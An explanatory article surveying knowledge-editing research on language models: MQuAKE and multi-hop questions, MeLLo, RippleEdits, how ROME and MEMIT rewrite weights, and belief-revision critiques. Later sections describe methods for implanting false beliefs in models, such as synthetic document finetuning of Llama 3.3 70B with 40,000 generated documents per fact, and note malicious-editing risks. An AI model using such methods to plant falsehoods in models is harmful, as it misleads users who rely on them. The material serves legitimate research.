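# Zexuan Zhong's knowledge-editing findings and what they imply for reliably changing what a language model knows

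## MQuAKE: recalling an edited fact and reasoning from it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. In the process it learns facts, which it stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change single facts in a trained model without retraining it. For several years researchers judged editing methods mainly by whether the model repeated the new fact.

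Zexuan Zhong, then a doctoral student of Danqi Chen at Princeton University, and four co-authors set edited models a harder test in *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They asked the models questions whose answers should change because of the edit. The models recalled the edited facts accurately but got most of these questions wrong.

### Why and how people edit models

A language model's knowledge ends where its training text ends. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model from 2019 that might still favour Theresa May over Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Training on newer text only partly solves this, because training to predict the next word favours whatever the text repeats most often, which may not be the most recent fact (*Memorization vs. Reasoning*, 2025). Retraining a large model for every change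 in the news costs too much. Retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and puts them into the model's prompt, helps somewhat. Editing is appealing because it would correct the model itself cheaply. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, had in mind search models that keep up with breaking news and companies that want a model to know their own products.

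Knowledge-editing methods usually represent a fact as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). A knowledge edit is meant to replace the object of one fact triple in a trained model while leaving unrelated facts alone.

MQuAKE covers four editors. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new statement, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on a single example tends to overfit, meaning the model learns that sentence and little else. Their method, MEND, trains small auxiliary networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which training would push the weights) into a more targeted change. The other two, ROME and MEMIT, are locate-and-edit methods, which rewrite weights in layers thought to store a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, which edits one middle layer,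 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the edit over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

The older tests check three things, which the MEMIT paper illustrates with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The edited model should complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball", give the same answer to a paraphrase such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?", and leave unrelated facts unchanged, such as the fact that Kobe Bryant played basketball.

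ROME did well on such checks when it edited made-up facts from a collection called CounterFact into GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters (another word for weights). After the edit, the new object was more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, which should not change, the old object was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts from another collection into the same model, which then recalled 96.7% of them.

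### Chains of facts

If Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" has to change too. That answer isn't edited directly, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it already stores, which is who Sunak is married to. MQuAKE is a collection of multi-hop questions like this one, whose answers require chaining two or more facts.

To build MQuAKE, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues drew chains of two, three or four triples from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, using only 37 common relations and frequently mentioned entities. In each chain, the object of one triple is the subject of the next. They kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time, so that a wrong answer from the unedited model could not be due to a failure to recall the individual facts. They then used GPT-3.5 to write three phrasings of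 a question for each chain.

MQuAKE has two datasets. MQuAKE-CF holds 9,218 cases, each with one to four counterfactual edits, which are false facts that the researchers made up. Most published results use a subset of 3,000 of these cases. MQuAKE-T holds 1,868 cases, each with one real update that the researchers found by comparing an older and a newer copy of Wikidata. Of these, 1,421 need only two hops.

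One counterfactual case starts from the animated film *WALL-E*. In the original chain its creator is Andrew Stanton, Stanton's employer is Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, so the right answer before editing is Emeryville. The case then calls for two edits:

- (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton) becomes (WALL-E, creator, James Watt).
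- (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Glasgow) becomes (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Beijing).

The edits don't change the fact that James Watt, the Scottish engineer, worked for the University of Glasgow. The chain now runs from WALL-E to Watt to the university to Beijing, so Beijing is the only right answer. A model could correctly state, when asked, that Watt created WALL-E and that the university has its headquarters in Beijing, yet still answer the full question with Emeryville.

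Three measures distinguish these possibilities. *Edit success* is how often the edited model gives the new object when asked directly about the edited fact. *Instance-wise accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model gets every link of the new chain right when asked about each separately, including the unedited links. *Multi-hop accuracy* is how often the model answers the chained question correctly in at least one of its three phrasings.

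### What happened to the edited models

The results here come from the September 2024 revision of *MQuAKE* (2023), for which the researchers corrected their data and reran their main experiments. On the counterfactual cases, with each case's edits applied separately, MEMIT reached 96.2% edit success on GPT-J. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly by the old facts before editing, but only 7.0% correctly by the new facts afterward. On the real updates, ROME had 100% edit success but 0.3% accuracy on the chained questions.

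Chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked examples to get the model to write out each link before it answers, raised the scores of some editors, including ROME, but brought none of them back to the level of the unedited model. When the researchers applied the edits from hundreds or thousands of cases to one model at once, multi-hop accuracy fell further for every editor they tried.

These 2023 results come from small models. The main experiments used GPT-J and Vicuna-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 reason far better than either. Researchers still use the test, sometimes on GPT-J, where *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method, using the corrected 3,000-case set. The gap also persists in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing*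 (2026), which reports high edit success across its models but much lower accuracy on chained questions, with the widest gaps in the smaller models.

### MeLLo: leaving the weights alone

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues also proposed a way round the problem. Their method, MeLLo, makes no change to the weights and keeps the edited facts as plain sentences in an external memory. The model then works through a chained question in a loop. For *WALL-E* it goes like this:

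1. The model splits off a first subquestion: who created WALL-E?
2. It gives a tentative answer from its own weights: Andrew Stanton.
3. A retriever, a separate program that compares texts for similarity, fetches the stored fact closest to the subquestion: the creator of WALL-E is James Watt.
4. The model judges whether that fact contradicts its tentative answer. Here it does, so the model takes James Watt. Had there been no contradiction, it would have kept its own answer.
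5. It forms the next subquestion (who employed James Watt?) and repeats the steps until it reaches a final answer.

With Vicuna-7B as the model, MeLLo answered 84.4% of the real-update questions correctly when its memory held one case's edit, 56.3% when it held edits from 100 cases, and 51.3% when it held edits from all 1,868. Even the lowest score was far above those of the weight-editing methods. MeLLo also did better with larger models, up to 175 billion parameters.

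The fall occurs because the retriever always returns something, and a fuller memory holds more sentences that look relevant but are not. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a re-examination led by Shaochen Zhong of Rice University, traces one such error. The subquestion was who runs Twitter, and the memory held an edit naming Parag Agrawal. MeLLo instead retrieved an edit in which Steve Jobs runs CBS, and the model continued the chain with Elon Musk. Splitting the question into subquestions can also cause errors. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) describes cases in which the subquestions do not match the granularity of the stored facts, so the model misses an edit altogether.

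MeLLo's accuracy depends heavily on the model that runs it. In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues tested it on a set of more complex questions and measured 39.47% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini and 3.83% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Answering from such a memory doesn't establish that a model believes the new fact, but MeLLo's scores show at least that the chained questions can be answered when the new facts are available.

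### Are editors "hard coding" facts?

MQuAKE concludes that editors were "hard coding" new facts into the weights. On this reading, the edit ties a new object to the wording of a direct question without connecting it to the rest of what the model has learned.

Before any editing, GPT-J could recall every link of every original chain but still missed 59.5% of the chained questions, so it was already poor at chaining. The 40.5% it answered correctly may overstate its ability, because plenty of text mentions *WALL-E*, Pixar and Emeryville together, and a model can learn that association without following any chain. No text mentions *WALL-E* alongside the University of Glasgow, so the edited model has to chain facts where the unedited one may sometimes have relied on association. Some of the drop to 7.0% could come from that difference in difficulty.

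In-context editing helps to separate the two explanations because it states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *Benchmarking Safety Risks* found that in-context editing's accuracy on chained questions also trails well behind its edit success, so some of the gap comes from the model's reasoning, not just from rewriting weights. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a finer design for the same purpose, scoring the edited link, the unedited link and the two-link question separately for ROME-style edits on GPT-J.

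A stronger model trained in a different way does much better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained the recent open model Qwen3 on stories built around each new fact, together with multi-hop questions about it. On MQuAKE-CF, the model recalled 99.0% of the edits and answered between 82.8% and 87.1% of the questions about their consequences, depending on the type of question. The same model scored between 89.8% and 93.5% with the right facts in its prompt. Changing a model's weights can therefore enable it to reason from a new fact as well as recall it. "Hard coding" seems a fair description of what ROME and MEMIT do with a single triple, but not of weight changes in general.

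MQuAKE's scoring is lenient, giving a model full credit for a question even if it answers only one of three phrasings correctly. *PokeMQA* (2023) adds that a model can reach the right final answer through a wrong chain of reasoning, and proposes a stricter measure that also requires every intermediate answer to be correct. Both points suggest that 7.0% overstates how often the edited model reasoned its way to the answer.

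Faults in the data push the other way. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues found five kinds:

- **Clashes between edited and unedited cases.** One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen. Another asks for the continent of the country where Haasan holds citizenship, and its answer key still has Asia. With 100 cases edited, such clashes affect 2,013 of the 3,000 counterfactual cases and 1,421 of the 1,868 real-update cases.
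- **Clashes among edited cases.** With all 3,000 cases edited, 998 have an answer key that another case's edit makes wrong.
- **Missing links.** In 672 of the 3,000 cases, and 233 of the real-update cases, all three phrasings leave out part of the chain. One chain asks for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, and every phrasing asks for Mohler's own.
- **Contradictory edits.** Three cases disagree about who makes the Ford Mustang.
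- **Duplicates.** There are four in the 3,000-case set.

The clashes hardly affect the headline result. The researchers obtained the 96.2% and the 7.0% with only one edited case in force at a time, so edited cases could not clash, and MQuAKE never scored unedited cases. Missing links are the serious fault here. The September 2024 revision removed the clashes among edited cases and the contradictory edits, but left 633 cases with a missing link.

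The assumption least favourable to MQuAKE's conclusion is that GPT-J got all 633 of those questions right before editing and all of them wrong afterwards. Even then, its accuracy on the other 2,367 cases would fall from about 25% to about 9%.

Correcting the data changed the scores of the memory-based methods much more, and unevenly. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues compared MeLLo with their own method, GWalk, which stores edits as triples and looks them up by subject and relation. The table gives the percentage of questions that Vicuna-7B answered correctly, with 1,000 cases edited in the counterfactual set and all cases edited in the real-update set.

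| Method | Counterfactual, original | Counterfactual, 2024 revision | Counterfactual, Remastered | Real updates, original | Real updates, Remastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.63 | 30.84 | 44.37 |
| GWalk | 36.07 | 41.0 | 57.37 | 46.41 | 54.88 |

The faults in the counterfactual set had made a good method look worse than it was but had barely affected a weak one's score. That makes sense, since a wrong answer key doesn't hurt the score of a method that would have missed the question anyway. After the correction, MeLLo's accuracy still falls as more edits are stored. With Qwen2.5-7B, it correctly answered 34% of the edited cases when 100 were in memory and 23.1% when all 3,000 were.

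Weight-editing methods still scored poorly on a subset free of clashes. With edits from at least 100 cases, ROME scored under 1% on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and MEND scored between about 7% and 13%. ROME writes one fact at a time and was meant as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. The MEMIT paper had already found that recall itself drops to 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits in a row. ROME's low score may therefore reflect accumulated damage to the model as well as a failure to reason from new facts.

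### The argument

Results like these suggest a general argument about changing what a model knows:

1. After a knowledge edit, the model recalls the new fact.
2. The consequences of the new fact do not follow in its other answers.
3. A dependable change of knowledge requires that they do.
4. So such edits are not dependable changes of knowledge.

The evidence for the first step is good, at least for modest numbers of edits. The second is well supported for fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT on small models, but the Qwen3 result is a reason not to generalize it to every method. The evidence for the second step also covers only one kind of consequence, chains that end in a single answer, while RippleEdits, another 2023 benchmark, covers several more. The third step is not an experimental finding and depends on the purpose of the edit. Recall and paraphrase may be enough for someone who only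 wants a chatbot to name the current prime minister, but someone correcting a false belief about a drug also has to consider what the model will infer from the correction.

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues wrote about keeping models up to date, and other researchers examined the safety implications. The ROME paper had warned in 2022 that direct editing could plant malicious misinformation in a model. In 2026, *Benchmarking Safety Risks* used MQuAKE's questions to measure how much a planted falsehood affects a model's reasoning.

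## Ripple effects, and why a local edit rarely reaches them

If an edited fact is taken as true, some related facts must change with it and others must stay the same. These are the edit's ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to measure them.

Some edits have far more consequences than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Making Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince would change little. Cohen and colleagues use this second edit to illustrate their six criteria.

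| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | In the Prince example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow logically from the edit change too | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The model can combine the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The model can combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe |
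| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation survive | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unaffected facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother is still the same person |

MQuAKE's questions fall under the two compositionality criteria. Deciding what follows from an edit takes some judgement. Siblings usually share a mother, for instance, so the Prince edit arguably puts Carminowe's mother in doubt. The researchers settled such questions with handwritten rules for 54 relations, and they tested only facts within two hops of the edit.

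### Scores on RippleEdits

The benchmark has 4,000 edits. Half are real facts recently added to Wikidata, and the rest are false facts, split evenly between randomly chosen entities and entities with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked directly, and a question only if the model had known its underlying facts beforehand. A low score therefore can't result from a failed edit or missing knowledge.

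"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38% and 66%. Subject aliasing was easy, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalization was much harder, especially for popular entities, which have more facts that depend on the edit. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random entities but 5.5% for popular ones. Relation specificity was also poor. On GPT-2 XL, the three editors left only 34% to 39% of the tested facts intact.

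In-context editing, here with a prompt beginning "Imagine that", did better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. These models could evidently work out many consequences of a fact they had just read, but not when ROME had written the same fact into their weights.

The researchers also sorted 200 failures by type for each combination of model and editing method. When ROME-edited LLaMA failed, it gave the old answer 20.5% of the time, abstained 45% of the time with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text 34.5% of the time. Across all the combinations, at least 68% of failures were abstentions, wrong objects or unrelated text. A failed edit therefore usually disturbs the neighbouring facts without updating them, rather than leaving the old knowledge untouched.

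Newer editors have not solved this. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the editors updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed but also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, updated 66.8% but disturbed 71.2%.

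### What a locate-and-edit method changes

A language model of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector (a list of numbers). Within the layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Locate-and-edit methods treat a weight matrix $W$ in the MLP as a lookup table whose input vectors are keys and whose output vectors are values.

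Suppose the edit is to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and records the key $k^*$ at the last token of her name, in one chosen layer.
2. It searches for a value $v^*$ that would make the model answer "English" if the layer produced it at that point.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k^*$ now yields $v^*$, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

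The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*},$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives $Wk^*$ plus exactly the missing difference, so the result is $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the size of the change depends on $(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k$, which is close to zero when $k$ has little in common with $k^*$. The edit therefore acts only when something resembling $k^*$ passes through the edited layer. MEMIT works on the same principle.

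### Is the fact stored where the editor looks?

The "locate" half of the method uses causal tracing. Researchers add noise to the subject's tokens so that the model loses the answer, then restore the original hidden states a few layers at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues chose to edit early and middle layers based on tracing results averaged over many facts.

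Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing finds the best layer for editing individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at nine different layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

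This study measured whether the edit itself succeeds, not its ripple effects, and its largest model was GPT-J. But it undermines the idea that a fact is stored in one place and the editor overwrites it there. Hase and colleagues suggest instead that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Consistent with this, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* later found that after ROME edits, the original answer was still among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases. If the old fact survives elsewhere in the model, a question that reaches it by another route may still elicit it.

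### Chained questions look facts up later

In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found such a route in GPT-J. One of their examples changes the capital of Spain to Hartford. The edited model answers Hartford when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship. The second question doesn't mention Spain, so the model has to work out the country first.

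To see when the model looks up the second fact, the researchers decoded the hidden state at the question's last token into words at each layer. In two-link questions, the unnamed intermediate entity (here Spain) was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the intermediate entity in the MLPs of layers 17 to 21 made the answer less probable, while suppressing an unrelated word had almost no effect. The model therefore looks up the second fact in later layers, at the end of the question. By then the text has already passed through the early layers that the editor changed, where no key for "Spain" was present to trigger the edit.

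If this is right, editing an early layer should work when the edited fact is the first link and fail when it is the second. PMET, another locate-and-edit method, showed this pattern. The model answered 64.3% of questions correctly in the first case and 2.9% in the second. Editing a later layer should reverse the pattern, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* reports that it does. With ROME edits at layer 5, accuracy was 28.3% for first-link facts and 3.9% for second-link facts. At layer 20, accuracy was 3.3% and 10.0%.

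Still, 10.0% is low for edits in the right place, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Late edits also work less well when the prompt is reworded. When the model was asked directly for an edited second-link fact in different words, accuracy fell from 79.7% with edits at layer 5 to 28.1% with edits at layer 20. The keys from the original and reworded prompts also become less alike in later layers. Their similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

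Unedited models have trouble with these questions too. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied two-link questions in Llama-3-8B, an open model with 32 layers. When the model answered correctly, they could detect the intermediate entity at the end of the question in 67.8% of cases, on average from about layer 13. For second-link facts that the model knew but could never use in a chain, they detected it in only 17.7% of cases, and not until about layer 21. Copying the entity's representation to the end of the question repaired many of these answers, but an editor that only rewrites the fact does not address this weakness.

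### A name tied to an answer

A third explanation is that the edit ties the subject's name to the new answer, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. They used nine locate-and-edit methods to write 2,000 edits from each of four datasets into Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then gave the models negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where the new answer, "English", would be wrong.

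Failure is plausible here because these models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of her name is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited value enters the computation either way, and only later processing can account for the "not".

The table shows MEMIT's results on Llama-3-8B. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of the time the model produced the edit's new object. For the third, the researchers made the edit with a negated sentence ("is not English") and tested it with a plain prompt. The last column shows how often the model judged a statement of the new fact true.

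| Dataset | Plain prompt | Negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |

Edited models ignore negation in many cases, but how often depends heavily on the dataset and the measure. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets, which the Wiki-Counterfact results don't support. Whichever method was used, Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer to at most 8.2% of the negated prompts in that dataset. By a looser measure, the new object was still more probable than the old one for 80.3% of those prompts after editing with MEMIT, even though the model seldom produced it.

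A more serious problem is that the paper gives no negation results for unedited models as a control. Unedited Llama-3-8B might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". In that case the edit would have replaced one wrong continuation with another, and the error would come from how the model handles negation. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the 69.4% comes from editing.

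For the true-or-false test, the researchers questioned the unedited models only to decide which statements to leave out. They dropped statements that a model called true both before and after the edit but kept those it called true before and false after, which biases the scores downward. Even so, Llama-3-8B called more than 60% of the remaining statements true on three datasets. That may mean the edit conveys more than a link between two words, although a strong enough link could also make the statement look true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B called only 37.3% of the statements true on Multi-CounterFact and 13.6% on Wiki-Counterfact.

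*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* provides better evidence for this explanation, from a test that does include an unedited model. The researchers edited the first link of two-link questions and counted correct final answers before and after removing the intermediate answer from the model's predictions. Removing it raised the count only from 121 to 125 for unedited GPT-J, but from 85 to 121 after ROME edits at layer 5. In 36 cases, then, the edited model gave the newly edited object when the correct final answer was its next prediction.

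### Repaired editors

One could argue that the fault lies in particular methods and that better ones can fix it. Researchers have tried at least four fixes aimed at chained questions. The table compares each with an ordinary editor on the same model, but the test sets differ, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Repair | Model | Ordinary editor | Accuracy on chained questions, ordinary (%) | Repaired (%) |
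|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFMET | GPT-J | PMET | 11.2 | 23.0 |
| Redundant editing | GPT-J | ROME | 16.1 | 31.6 |
| CaKE | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 11.5 | 57.3 |
| MCircKE | GPT-J | ROME | 23.2 | 59.3 |

IFMET, from Zhang and colleagues, edits the early layers with the usual prompt and then the later layers with a two-link prompt that ends in the edited fact. Accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4% on questions where the edited facts came late in the chain. Using the two-link prompts on early layers brought no gain, which supports the explanation by depth. But the prompts drew on MQuAKE's own facts, so some may overlap with the chains in the test. In the same experiment, unedited GPT-J already gave the "new" answer to 7.7% of the questions, presumably by coincidence, so PMET's 11.2% was hardly an improvement.

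*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* proposes redundant editing, which writes the same fact into six layers from the 5th to the 20th. This roughly doubled accuracy, but the share of facts about similar subjects that survived fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

CaKE changes every layer rather than choosing one. For each new fact, Yao and colleagues generate small exercises that require the model to use it. If the edit makes someone a Japanese citizen, one exercise describes three people wearing different colours, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, the model is told which page of a book mentions each country and must give the page for that person's country. The model trains on these exercises through LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the model. The model's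 scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

MCircKE, the method proposed in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, also uses LoRA but trains only the components that seem to take part in answering a chained question. On GPT-J it scored 59.3%, slightly above CaKE's 56.3%. The choice of components matters, since in a test on the smaller GPT-2 Large, MCircKE scored 67.7%, compared with 15.1% when the same number of connections were chosen at random. But the method finds the components by running a chained prompt built from the test case's original facts. This requires knowing in advance which chain the test will use, and someone correcting a real model would not know that. The researchers also tested only one edit at a time.

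The two most successful repairs are forms of training, not rewrites of a single stored association. Like the training of Qwen3 on background stories, they provide little evidence about whether a local edit can also update the facts that follow from it. Chained questions also don't show whether a repair preserves the facts that should stay the same. Huang and colleagues address both updating and preservation with an editor that plans each edit together with its neighbouring facts and rejects edits it rates as too risky. They report improvements of at least 7.0% on RippleEdits in both.

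Even after editing with CaKE, a gap remains between recall and reasoning. Llama-3-8B answered 90.6% of the individual links correctly but only 57.3% of the chained questions, and Llama-3-70B, the largest model tested, answered 93.5% and 65.4%. Model size made a bigger difference to ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA training on the new facts alone reached 27.6% on the counterfactual chains with the 8-billion-parameter model and 53.2% with the 70-billion-parameter one. On MQuAKE's real updates, the larger model reached 90.6% with LoRA alone and 94.6% with CaKE. Yao and colleagues lacked the computing power to run ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit at that size, so their results don't show whether a larger model would also narrow the gap for locate-and-edit methods.

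## When an edit counts as a change of belief

The third step of the argument about dependable edits was that a model given a new fact must also accept its consequences. Philosophers have long studied a similar requirement for people in work on belief revision, which concerns how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) treat knowledge editing as a case of belief revision and list twelve problems with it, four of which directly concern the third step.

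### What should follow from an edit?

A new fact often leaves open what else should change. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. A test of this edit would need a correct answer for Obama's nationality, but the edit doesn't establish one. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. It also arises when an edit only denies something. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't establish where they live now. MQuAKE avoids the problem by asking only about chains that end in a single answer.

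Edits also lack context. A typical one is a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or evidence. A person who heard this would want to know who said it, and would probably conclude that the speaker was mistaken. We want models to accept some changes and resist others, such as a user's attempt to plant a falsehood. Editing benchmarks don't distinguish between the two, so we can't tell from them whether a model was wrong to resist an edit.

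It's also unclear whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It learns from text by many people who disagree, and some researchers regard it as a simulator of those people with no beliefs of its own. If so, an edit might change what the model writes in one person's voice but not in another's. But later training on human ratings pushes chat models toward truthful and consistent answers, which may give them something closer to a single view of the world. When an edited model's other answers don't reflect what follows from the new fact, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or training that rewarded imitation over consistency.

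The fourth problem is that almost all editing tests replace a true answer with a false one, although one of the main reasons to edit a model is to fix its mistakes. Hase found earlier that planting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistaken beliefs, so the usual scores may overstate how well an editor would correct errors. One remedy is to test with events from after the model's training data ends.

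### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate exactly what should follow from each edit. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, using ten relations paired so that one affects the other, as where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They then trained a small language model of 83 million parameters on these sentences alone. It memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

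Their ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model, which holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability. It works by counting. If $c_o$ sentences give object $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$, then

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + c_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + c_{o'})}.$$

An edit counts as extra sentences stating the new fact, either 1,000 of them or just enough to raise its probability to at least 0.95. For a dependent fact, the reasoner averages over the possibilities for the fact it depends on:

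$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u).$$

In an artificial world where a person's most likely occupation depends on their university, one edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new university. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not update her occupation.

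This was typical of the 5,000 test cases. After being edited with a light form of LoRA, the language model gave the new object every time. For edits that should also have changed a dependent answer, its agreement with the ideal reasoner on that answer fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after. Its answers about other subjects hardly changed.

The model was tiny, and even before editing it had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so the 1% is weak evidence about large models. But the experiment makes the third step more precise. Many consequences of a fact are only probable, and a reliable edit should change the model's confidence in them by the right amount.

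### Belief depth

Another approach is to compare an edited fact with the facts that a model learned in ordinary training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call the degree of resemblance belief depth, and they measure it in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps the fact under scrutiny and direct challenge.
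- **Internal representation:** whether its hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four groups.

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
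| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each fact's description into many single-sentence edits. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on many generated documents written as if the fact were true.

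Synthetic document finetuning starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact holds. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact. The long description also reduces the problem of many possible worlds, because it can specify, for example, whether the Earth's year would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

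One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. In the tests, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and finetuned models generally used the implanted facts in such tasks, though less so when the facts were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them, and adding more edits per claim did not consistently help.

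This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it is designed for short triples rather than detailed stories. Document finetuning also had an advantage, because the descriptions behind the documents include some of the fact's implications. Still, the variety of the documents mattered. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the description worked about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

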